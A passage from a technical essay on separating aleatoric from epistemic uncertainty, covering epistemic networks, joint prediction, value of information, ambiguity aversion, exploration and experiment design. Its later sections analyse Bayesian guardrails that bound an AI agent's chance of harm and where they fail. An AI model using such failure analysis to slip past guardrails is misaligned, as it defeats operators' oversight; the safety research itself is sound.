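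They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using half of the photographs to calibrate and half to test. The aleatoric estimates got closer to the real disagreement among the labellers as $k$ grew, with a clear gain beyond two labels. The photographs with the highest epistemic share mostly showed objects from odd angles or cropped closely, which people recognised easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and the labellers did disagree about them.

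The guarantee requires many examples, and the number grows with the number of possible label combinations. With ten classes, two labels can form 55 combinations and ten labels can form 92,378. The guarantee also holds only on average over the cases the network treats alike, so a network that gave the same answer for every photograph could satisfy it by reporting all the variation between photographs as epistemic. It applies to new cases from the same source as the calibration data, so it offers little protection on unfamiliar inputs.

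For many questions, nobody can collect a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which occur once per patient, and an epidemic also happens only once. Where repeats are possible, the choice of what to repeat determines which uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Two opinions on one scan are based on the same image, but if the opinions come from two scans of the same leg, differences between the scans also count as noise. The labels also have to be right on average. If doctors share a mistaken belief, a network trained on pairs of their answers will report no epistemic uncertainty about it.

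### A random input that selects a theory

Osband and colleagues proposed *epistemic neural networks*, which take an extra random input called an epistemic index. Guilhoto and colleagues explain that each value of the index makes the network behave like a different theory, so an engineer can sample theories by sampling the index. For coin B, half of the index values might give 0.9 and the other half 0.1. As data accumulate, training should reduce the index's effect on the output.

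The epinet in the table above is a small version that attaches to an existing network. It combines a fixed, randomly set part with a trained part. Its estimates were too low on both tasks, though it responded to the harder one.

Osband and colleagues, among others, have studied *joint prediction*, in which a model forecasts several outcomes together. On single flips of coin B, a network that always predicts 0.5 has an average surprise of 1 bit, and so does one that switches between 0.9 and 0.1 depending on the index. When each network forecasts two flips of the same coin together, and the second uses one index value for both flips, the average surprise is 2 bits for the first network and 1.68 for the second. For ten flips, it is 10 bits and about 5.7. A test on joint predictions can therefore give a better score to a network that represents its uncertainty about theories, which a test on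 single outcomes can't do.

Guilhoto and colleagues (2026) add a second index for chance, so that one index selects the theory and the other determines the outcome under it. They prove that the mutual information between the outcome and the first index goes to zero as data accumulate, if the network can represent the true process and training finds it. On three problems whose outcome distributions have several peaks, choosing new data by their lower bound on this mutual information matched or beat four other methods, none of which did well on all three.

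### Simulating many steps

A world model used for planning has to forecast long sequences, usually by simulating one step at a time. If it samples a new theory at every step, it treats coin B as if someone redrew it from the bag before each flip. The forecast for each single step is still right, but the forecast for the whole sequence is far too narrow. Each simulated future should instead keep one theory throughout and resample only the noise.

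In $n$ flips of coin B, the variance of the number of heads is $0.09n + 0.16n^2$ if the simulation keeps the same theory throughout and $0.25n$ if it redraws the theory before each flip. The first variance grows faster because an error in the theory pushes every step in the same direction, while noise partly cancels over time.

| Flips ahead | Expected heads | Standard deviation, one theory throughout | Standard deviation, new theory at each step |
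|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 5 |

If 80 heads in 100 flips meant disaster, the redrawing simulation would estimate the chance of disaster at less than one in a billion, when the true chance is about a half.

PETS, a planning algorithm that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, simulates possible futures with an ensemble of networks. One variant uses a single network throughout each simulated future. This preserves epistemic uncertainty only if the networks have learned different predictions. The eight networks in Young's experiment all learned to answer 0.5, so keeping the same one would make no difference.

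A model can also get the right spread without sampling a theory if it forecasts each step from the simulated results of the earlier ones. For coin B, it would raise its forecast of heads after each simulated head, as Bayes' rule requires, and ten heads in a row would be as probable as if it had sampled one theory and used it for all ten flips. A network trained on pairs forecasts its second answer this way, and a network trained on longer sequences from the same coin would learn to do it for every flip.

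A simulation should not keep one theory throughout if the world itself may change. If there is a one-in-ten chance before each flip that somebody replaces the coin with another from the bag, the simulation should redraw the bias with the same probability. The standard deviation of the number of heads over 100 flips is then about 17, between the two values in the table.

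## When does the split change what one should do?

A person who must call one flip, with no chance to learn anything first, should treat coins A and B alike. The forecast is 0.5 for both, so heads and tails are equally good calls and the bet is worth the same on either coin.

### One choice with nothing left to learn

The same holds for any single choice. Write $u(a, y)$ for the utility of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The expected utility of an action is an average over the outcomes within each theory and then over the theories:

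$$\sum_t w_t \sum_y p_t(y)\,u(a,y) = \sum_y \bar p(y)\,u(a,y)$$

The theories and their weights affect the right-hand side only through the posterior predictive $\bar p$. Someone who knows $\bar p$ and maximises expected utility therefore has no use for the split.

This fits Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice, in which people act as if a single probability distribution governed the outcomes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as reducing uncertainty (unknown odds) to risk (known odds).

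The forecast doesn't have to be exact. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove in *From Predictions to Decisions* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a forecast's expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive is $d$ nats, then acting on the forecast instead of the posterior predictive lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 0.005$, the reduction is at most 0.1.

The split can change what one should do if more evidence is available before the choice, if the choice is one of a series, or, more controversially, if the person choosing dislikes unknown odds for their own sake.

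### What a look is worth

Suppose the bet pays +1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one. Without more information, its expected value is 0 on either coin. Watching one practice flip first doesn't change that for coin A. But coin B has a 0.82 chance of landing on the same side again, so betting on that side has an expected value of $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$. The bettor should therefore pay up to 0.64 to watch one flip of coin B and nothing to watch coin A.

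Decision analysts call this quantity the *expected value of sample information*. It is the best expected payoff after seeing the data, averaged over what the data might show, minus the best expected payoff now. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces it to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and shows that mutual information is the special case in which the decision is to report a probability and the penalty is the negative log of the probability given to the actual outcome.

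For other decisions, the value of an observation can differ greatly from the information it provides in bits. If a coin's probability of heads is either $p$ or $1-p$, with equal chance, seeing one flip is worth $(2p-1)^2$ to the bettor. When $p = 0.51$, that is 0.0004.

A second flip of coin B does not raise the expected value of the bet. A bettor who has seen one head will call heads. If the second flip is also a head, the call stays the same, and if it is a tail, the two calls are equally good. The second flip still carries 0.211 bits of information about the coin. A third flip raises the expected value by about 0.12, because it can break a tie, and unlimited flips would raise it to 0.8.

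An observation can improve a decision only if it could change the action one takes. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 60% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The epistemic uncertainty about the next flip is 0.09 bits, but heads is the better call in both cases, so practice flips can't improve the bet.

A bettor who plays repeatedly and sees the results gets information without paying extra for it, but has to choose which bets to learn from. Wen and colleagues give an example that can be restated with slot machines. Nine machines pay 1 or 0 at random, like coin A. The tenth either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The forecast for a single play is 0.5 on every machine. Over 100 plays, a bettor who stays with one of the nine expects to win 50, while one who tries the tenth first and stays with it if it pays expects to win almost 75. An agent that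 has only the ten forecasts can't tell which machine is worth trying, so the number of plays it needs to find that machine is roughly proportional to the number of machines.

### Choices that share a theory

When several choices depend on the same unknown theory, the best set of choices may not consist of the best individual ones. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types. The table gives the chance that the user enjoys each film.

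| Film | User of type 1 | User of type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest averages, but there is a 13% chance that the user will enjoy neither of them. A user of either type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 or film 2.

A wrong theory can also make every choice fail at once. Suppose a bettor must commit to 100 calls in advance, each winning 1.2 if correct and losing 1 if not.

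| Plan | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads 100 times on coin A | 10 | 11 |
| Call heads 100 times on coin B | 10 | 88 |
| Call heads 50 times and tails 50 times on coin B | 10 | 6.6 |

Somebody who would be ruined by losing 50 can safely take the plan for coin A, but calling heads every time on coin B would ruin them about half the time. The safest plan is to split the calls on coin B between heads and tails. Whichever side the coin favours, the gains on one set of calls offset the losses on the other, so the unknown bias cancels out. Splitting the calls can't cancel coin A's noise, because that noise is independent from flip to flip.

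The expected-utility argument still holds in these examples if the outcome $y$ is the whole sequence of flips instead of a single flip. A joint forecast of the sequence then contains everything the bettor needs, and the split is only one way to produce that forecast.

Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated choices. They adapt Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws one theory at random according to its weight, takes the action that is best under that theory, and then updates the weights. Their agent needs no explicit theories. It simulates $\tau$ results for every action from its joint forecast, draws a theory that fits the simulated results, and acts on it. Its expected total loss over $T$ steps, compared with always taking the best action, is at most

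$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\ln K} + \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T$$

for $K$ actions that pay 0 or 1, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the joint forecast in nats. The loss per step from the first term shrinks to zero over time, but the loss from the second doesn't. The bound is loose. With ten actions and perfect forecasts, it takes 5,000 simulated results per action to guarantee a long-run loss below 0.1 per step.

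A learner may need the joint forecast even if it is judged only on single flips. Suppose a system stores only its current forecast of 0.5. If the next flip lands heads, the forecast should rise to 0.82 for coin B and stay at 0.5 for coin A, but 0.5 alone doesn't identify the coin. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that any learner updating only from its own state and the newest observation must retain nearly all the information in the data about future sequences, or its forecasts of single outcomes will be less accurate.

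In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared a range of methods on simulated problems. How well a method did on decision tasks depended on the quality of its joint predictions. Some popular Bayesian deep-learning methods predicted single outcomes accurately but sequences of outcomes poorly.

### Disliking unknown odds

Many people would treat coins A and B differently even for a single bet. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known cases of this behavior in 1961. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

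No probabilities can justify both preferences. Preferring red to black means giving red the higher probability, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means giving black the higher probability, because yellow pays in both of those bets. The choices make sense only as a preference for known odds, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

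Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, turned it into a formula. They value an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_t w_t\,\varphi\!\left(\sum_y p_t(y)\,u(a,y)\right)$$

The inner sum is the action's expected utility under one theory. The function $\varphi$ (phi) transforms this number before the formula averages over theories. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as expected utility. If it curves downwards, as the square root does, a fall in expected utility lowers the result more than an equal rise increases it, so an action loses value when the theories disagree about it.

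One form they derive, for a constant degree of aversion $\alpha$, is $\varphi(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha x}$. The bet on coin A has an expected payoff of 0 under its only theory. A call of heads on coin B has an expected payoff of 0.8 under one theory and −0.8 under the other. With $\alpha = 1$, it is as bad as a certain loss of

$$\ln\frac{e^{0.8} + e^{-0.8}}{2} \approx 0.29$$

so this person would pay up to 0.29 to bet on coin A instead. With $\alpha = 5$, they would pay 0.66. For small $\alpha$, the penalty is roughly $\alpha/2$ times the variance of the theories' expected payoffs, which is the epistemic part of the variance decomposition.

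As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the penalty approaches 0.8, and the person comes to judge each action by the theory under which it does worst. This limit matches an older rule, *maxmin expected utility*, which uses a set of theories with no weights. Klibanoff and colleagues object in their 2002 working paper that a larger set in that rule could mean either less knowledge or more caution. In their own model, the weights describe what the person believes, and $\varphi$ describes how much they mind not knowing.

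*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for the smooth model when the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true theory. That belief fits coin B if the same coin is flipped repeatedly, but not if somebody draws a new coin before every flip, because no record of flips would show which kinds of coin were drawn.

People vary in how they treat unknown odds. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. They knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. A model with ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 42.9% of the subjects, and a model with a single probability distribution better explained those of 44.8%. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average, and the choices were about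 as consistent with expected utility as those in an otherwise identical experiment with known odds.

### Is the dislike rational?

Free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser, who can always ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must give up this guarantee and accept that irrelevant sunk costs can affect choices.

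In the urn example, information can be unwelcome. Suppose somebody prefers betting on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", but will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is yellow, both bets win. Otherwise the choice is between red and black, and they may well choose red if they dislike unknown odds. They would then always end up with the result of "red or yellow", the bet they liked less at the start. If they foresaw this, they would pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

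*The ambiguity aversion literature* argues that people who avoid unknown odds are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet with unknown odds can often manipulate those odds. If somebody who knows which kind coin B is offers an even bet on heads, the coin is probably the kind that lands tails. Bayes' rule covers this case without any special dislike of unknown odds, because the offer itself is evidence.

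The paper appeared in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* with several replies, including *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature fails to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. But he argues that a rational person facing unknown odds should aim for robustness, making choices that hold up under many theories, and may legitimately violate the usual rules of consistency.

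A simpler remedy than refusing the bet on coin B or paying to switch is to flip coin A to decide what to call. The chance of a correct call is then exactly 0.5 whichever kind coin B is, so the theories no longer differ on the bet. This works only if the bettor can take either side. An operator deciding whether to allow an action can't choose which outcome is harmful.

The best reason for caution is probably that the posterior weights may be wrong. The expected-utility argument assumes that $\bar p$ is the right forecast, but a network that has missed a theory or given it too little weight will return the wrong average. Giving extra weight to theories that predict bad outcomes guards against these errors.

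### Asking, abstaining and hedging

Now suppose a correct call pays 1, a wrong call costs 3, and the bettor may pass and get nothing. Calling is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so with a forecast of 0.5 the bettor should pass on both coins.

The bettor should simply pass on coin A, but should ask for a look at coin B before deciding. The look raises the chance of a correct call to 0.82 and the value of the bet to $0.82 - 3 \times 0.18 = 0.28$. A second look, which added nothing at even stakes, now adds 0.18 because the bettor can pass if the two looks disagree.

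Total uncertainty determines whether to answer now, and epistemic uncertainty helps determine whether asking for data is worthwhile. A system that passes every uncertain case to a doctor wastes the doctor's time on cases like coin A, unless the doctor can order a test that the system didn't consider.

If nobody can reduce the noise, one can only prepare for both outcomes. A hospital that can't predict which night will be busy can keep extra staff on call, an engineer can add a backup valve from a separate batch, and a bettor can lower the stake. These measures also help with epistemic uncertainty when there is no time to learn.

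All of this depends on the quality of the estimates. The eight networks in Young's simulated worlds all learned to output 0.5, so they would put the value of a look at zero for a coin like B, when its true value is 0.64. This error would lead them to skip a look they should take.

### Curiosity and caution in world models

An agent that explores on its own needs some reward for learning. Rewarding it for outcomes that its world model predicts badly is simple, but this fails when there is a source of pure noise. The standard illustration is a "noisy TV" that shows random pictures. An agent in front of it never learns to predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching and stops exploring.

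Maximum entropy sampling has the same weakness. An agent that seeks surprise would flip coin B at most once and then flip coin A forever. An agent that seeks mutual information, as BALD does, would start with coin B and move on to something else once it had learned which kind of coin B is.

Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) uses an ensemble to guide exploration. The agent simulates possible futures in a learned world model and seeks out those where the ensemble members' predictions disagree. It therefore avoids the noisy TV only if those predictions converge where outcomes are random.

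When an agent can't collect new data, uncertainty should have the opposite effect on its plans. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues also published in 2020, learns from a fixed set of records. It trains a world model on them and plans with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

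Without a penalty for uncertain estimates, a planner will choose "false treasures", as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose 100 actions are all really worth 0. The model's estimates are typically off by 0.1 for the half that the records cover well, and by 1 for the other half. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which is almost always an unfamiliar one estimated at about 2.2. If it first subtracts three times the typical error from each estimate, it will usually pick a familiar action, whose estimate is roughly right.

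This is consistent with the expected-utility argument. An exact posterior average would be close to 0 for the unfamiliar actions if the prior assigned most actions a value of about 0. The penalty makes up for using the model's best fit instead of that average. If $u$ also includes noise, the planner will avoid actions that are reliably good on average but whose results vary from one occasion to the next. That is reasonable for somebody who dislikes risk, but it doesn't protect against the model's mistakes.

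### Choosing experiments

Several recent systems, including PiEvo, use disagreement between theories to choose scientific experiments. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe one that first concentrates on telling candidate mechanisms apart:

1. A small language model proposes many mechanisms that could explain the data so far. A larger model turns these into a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of experiments that could distinguish them.
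2. If confidence in the leading hypothesis is low, the system runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most. If confidence is high, it runs one that will improve the leading hypothesis's numerical values.
3. The system fits the candidates to the enlarged data. It then fits the best one again to resampled versions of the data, and lowers its confidence if the results vary.
4. The cycle repeats until the budget for experiments runs out.

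Kabra and colleagues tested it on three sets of simulated problems, using GPT-4o-mini as the larger model. The table gives the share of problems where each method found exactly the right formula or network.

| Problems | LLM-AutoSciLab | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered laws of physics (NewtonBench) | 67.6% | 24.5% (Bayesian optimisation) |
| 57 enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% (Bayesian experimental design) |
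| 45 gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% (GIES, which uses a fixed dataset) |

On the physics problems, a method that fits formulas to a fixed dataset predicted the numbers accurately in 74.5% of cases but found the right formula in only 24.1%. Many wrong formulas fit the data, and only a well-chosen experiment could rule them out.

LLM-AutoSciLab's lead on the enzyme reactions is two problems out of 57. But its rival, which chooses experiments to distinguish mechanisms from a fixed list, solved 78% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43% of the hard ones. The hard reactions involve mechanisms outside the standard textbook set, so the rival's failure on them looks like a result of misspecification. Proposing new mechanisms probably matters as much here as choosing between candidates.

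When Kabra and colleagues removed the step that chooses experiments by disagreement, performance fell substantially on all three sets. The strongest competing systems that choose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the full system.

However, the simulated experiments had no noise. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) lists the lack of a physical laboratory's noise, failures and costs among the system's limitations. Without noise, each candidate mechanism predicts every result with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and total uncertainty equals the disagreement between candidates. The tests therefore can't show whether the system would avoid the noisy TV.

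In a real laboratory, the experiment on which predictions disagree most may be a bad choice because its results may also be noisy. Suppose two equally likely mechanisms predict results that differ by 10 units in one experiment, where the noise has a standard deviation of 100, and by only 2 units in another, where the standard deviation is 1. Kirsch's upper bound on mutual information is 0.002 bits for the first experiment and 0.5 bits for the second. The lower bound that Guilhoto and colleagues use also accounts for noise, so an experiment scores high only if the networks' disagreement is large relative to the noise they predict.

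## Can uncertainty over theories put a limit on the chance of harm?

An operator who must allow or block an action would like to know its true chance of harm, which is the chance given by whichever theory is right. Suppose the data leave three theories standing:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

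The last column adds up to the average chance of harm, about 1.1%, so an operator with a limit of 5% would allow the action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the chance of harm under a single "cautious" theory instead, the one with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. Here that is theory 3, under which the chance is 90%, so the operator would block the action.

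If the weights are right, the average is accurate, and about 1.1% of such actions will cause harm. The operator can also learn from the first accident, which would raise the weight on theory 3 to 0.83 and the average to 75%. But that doesn't help if the first accident is a catastrophe. The cautious rule is for operators who want to keep the true chance of harm below 5%, not just the average.

Testing alone can't put a limit on the chance of harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that the law should require safety tests of AI systems, but that these tests are not enough. He also wants a mathematical bound on the chance of harm.

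### When the data are independent

The simplest bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process and that the true theory has some prior weight. (If the truth is missing from the list, the posterior settles on the nearest theory instead, and the bound covers only what that theory predicts.)

The odds of the true theory against any single rival then grow exponentially. This is not enough when there are infinitely many rivals, because each rival's weight could shrink without their total weight shrinking. A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 solves this problem. It shows that if the true theory were drawn at random from the prior, the weight on it would approach 1 with probability 1. On a countable list, every theory with prior weight has a positive chance of being drawn, so the result must hold for each of them.

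After enough data, the truth therefore outweighs every rival. Write $w^*$ and $h^*$ for the truth's weight and chance of harm, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde h$ for those of the cautious theory. Then

$$w^*\,\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde w\,\tilde h \;\ge\; w^*\,h^*$$

The first step holds because the true theory has the most weight, and the second holds because the cautious theory has the largest product of weight and chance of harm. Dividing by $w^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$, so the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance the cautious theory gives.

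The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. Suppose theory 3 is true but its weight is only 0.0005, and theory 2 has a weight of 0.0995. Theory 2 then has the largest product, so the cautious rule gives a 1% chance of harm when the true chance is 90%. The rule can even give a lower chance of harm than the weighted average. If one theory has a weight of 0.5 and a 10% chance of harm, and fifty others each have a weight of 0.01 and a 90% chance, the rule gives 10% and the average is 50%.

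Once the true theory dominates, the average over theories is nearly right too. If the true theory has a weight of 0.99, the average is within one percentage point of the true chance of harm. The cautious theory's remaining advantage is that it can't underestimate that chance.

### When the data depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations are not independent draws, because what it has learned affects what it tries next. It may never try the action that would distinguish two theories, and then the true theory may never become the more probable one.

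Suppose the true theory gives the first flip of a coin a 5% chance of heads, a rival theory gives it a 100% chance, and both give the same probabilities for every later flip. The first flip lands heads in one run out of twenty. When it does, the odds of the true theory against its rival fall by a factor of 20, and no later flip can restore them.

Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory rarely does much worse than this. Their proof uses the inverse of the true theory's weight. Suppose coin B lands heads 90% of the time and the theory that it does has a weight of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. A head raises the weight to 0.9 and lowers the inverse to 1.11, while a tail lowers the weight to 0.1 and raises the inverse to 10. The expected inverse after the flip is $0.9 \times 1.11 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, the same as before.

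This is true in general. If $p^*(z)$ is the true probability of a result $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new inverse weight, and averaging it over the results cancels $p^*(z)$:

$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_t w_t\,p_t(z)}{w^*\,p^*(z)} = \frac{1}{w^*}\sum_t w_t \sum_z p_t(z) = \frac{1}{w^*}$$

(The average is lower if the truth rules out a result that other theories allow.) A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a one-in-twenty chance of reaching twenty times its price, an investor could profit on average by buying it and selling when it got there, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

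So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, however long the agent runs. For coin B and $\delta = 0.05$, the weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.025. The actual chance that it ever falls below 0.025 is only about 1.2%, because tails would have to get two ahead of heads at some point.

### What the guarantee costs

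Write $P^*$ for the truth's prior. As long as $w^* \ge \delta P^*$, the true chance of harm satisfies

$$h^* = \frac{w^* h^*}{w^*} \le \frac{\max_t w_t h_t}{\delta P^*}$$

This is the paper's weak bound, and it is often useless. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005. A leading theory with a weight of 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of harm already makes the numerator 0.0005, so the bound is 1. For the three theories above, the same denominator gives a bound of 18. Neither bound limits the chance of harm, since a probability can't exceed 1.

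A stronger result avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any theory in this plausible set gives.

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest chance of harm | With a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1% | allow |
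| 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1% | allow |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 3 | 90% | block |

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory's weight always stays above $\alpha$. In that case the true theory always passes the test and stays in the set, because the combined weight of the theories never exceeds 1. The true chance of harm is then at most the highest chance given by any theory in the set. With a prior of $P^* = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail keeps theory 3 and blocks the action.

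The guarantee covers every action at once. As long as the set still contains the true theory, a planner that searches thousands of actions for "false treasures" can't find one whose true chance of harm exceeds the highest chance that any theory in the set gives for that action. Averaging over the theories doesn't guarantee this.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten visible features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features earn reward. An action's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible hidden list.

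The game explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, roughly the average reward of the best action in a typical game. Otherwise it lasts up to 25 turns. The agent favours actions with high expected rewards, and these actions are also the most likely to cause an explosion. A guardrail removes any action whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a chosen limit, and the game ends if no actions are left. The results cover 10,000 games.

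| Guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true chance | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a 10% limit |
| The average over theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than with the true chance |
| The cautious theory | About as strict as the plausible set with $\alpha$ near 0 |
| The plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
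| The plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| The plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Blocks little, so frequent explosions |

In the first row, small risks add up even though the guardrail estimates each one exactly. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is 93%.

A second test measured how often the plausible set's maximum was at least as high as the true chance of harm when an agent chose actions at random. The theorem guarantees that this happens at least $1 - \alpha/P^*$ of the time. With a prior $P^*$ of 1/1,024, that bound is above zero only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005. For larger $\alpha$, the measured rate was well above the guaranteed one, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When an action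 had a 50% true chance of harm, a large $\alpha$ usually made the estimate too low.

The experiment's conditions were favourable, because the true theory was always among those the agent considered and the agent could calculate the posterior exactly. They also favoured the average over theories, which is well calibrated when the weights are right. The cautious rules should help most when the weights are wrong, but the experiment didn't test that case.

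### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent instead of adding a guardrail. Their agent adds world models to a set, from highest weight to lowest, until the set holds more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among the models in the set. With the three theories, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps only theories 1 and 2, while an agent with $\beta = 0.995$ keeps all three.

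Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It is more likely to ask when the mentor's value in that sample is much higher than the agent's own worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of asking falls to zero.

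Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, as long as a program with limited time and memory could detect it. The agent's list then includes a twin of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The data can't count against the twin before the event, because until then it predicts exactly what the truth predicts. If the agent keeps the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

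$$\frac{1-\beta}{\text{prior weight of the twin}}$$

Designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If the truth has a weight near 1 after a long period of watching the mentor, and describing the event takes 20 extra bits, the twin's weight is about one in a million. Keeping the chance of failure below 1% then requires a $\beta$ of about 0.99999999.

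The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect such agents to outperform human mentors at complex tasks too, but they support this only with informal arguments.

### A guardrail with one probability

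The 2026 guardrail for Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, only compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, and doesn't search for a cautious theory. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% under every theory if the system withholds the answer, and that releasing it has the risks in the first table. Releasing the answer then raises the average chance of harm from 0.1% to 1.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and raises the log-odds by 2.4. The guardrail would block the answer if its threshold were 1 and release it if its threshold were 3.

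The guardrail would produce the same result if a single theory with a weight of 1 gave a 1.1% chance of harm, so disagreement between theories affects the result only through the average.

The average probability of harm could still bound the true chance. The average is at least $w^* h^*$, so the true chance $h^*$ is at most the average divided by the truth's weight $w^*$. If that weight is at least 0.0005, guaranteeing a true chance below 5% requires an average below 0.0025%. This method avoids the search but is even stricter than the weak bound.

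### Blocking everything new

The kind of theory that makes Cohen and Hutter's agent safe also makes the harm bounds too cautious. For any untried action, some theory matches the leading one on everything observed so far but predicts that this action causes a disaster. If the extra prediction takes ten bits to describe, the theory has about a thousandth of the leading theory's weight. That is enough to stay in the plausible set when $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and the leading theory has a weight of 0.9. The guardrail then blocks the action, so the agent never gets the evidence that would refute the theory.

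Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A mentor helps with actions they are able and willing to try, but not much with actions that nobody has tried because they might be catastrophic. Blocking those actions may be the right choice anyway.

### The unknown prior

The operator must set $\alpha$ below $\delta P^*$ without knowing $P^*$, because it depends on which theory is true. If the prior halves with each bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 100 bits, $P^*$ is about $10^{-30}$. An $\alpha$ smaller than that would keep almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out.

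A period of safe observation helps, because the final posterior can serve as the new prior. If the true theory had reached a weight of 0.5 by then, an $\alpha$ just below 0.025 would be enough for $\delta = 0.05$. But the operator sees only that some theory has a weight of 0.5, and concluding that this theory is the true one assumes much of what the bound was supposed to prove.

### Searching for the cautious theory

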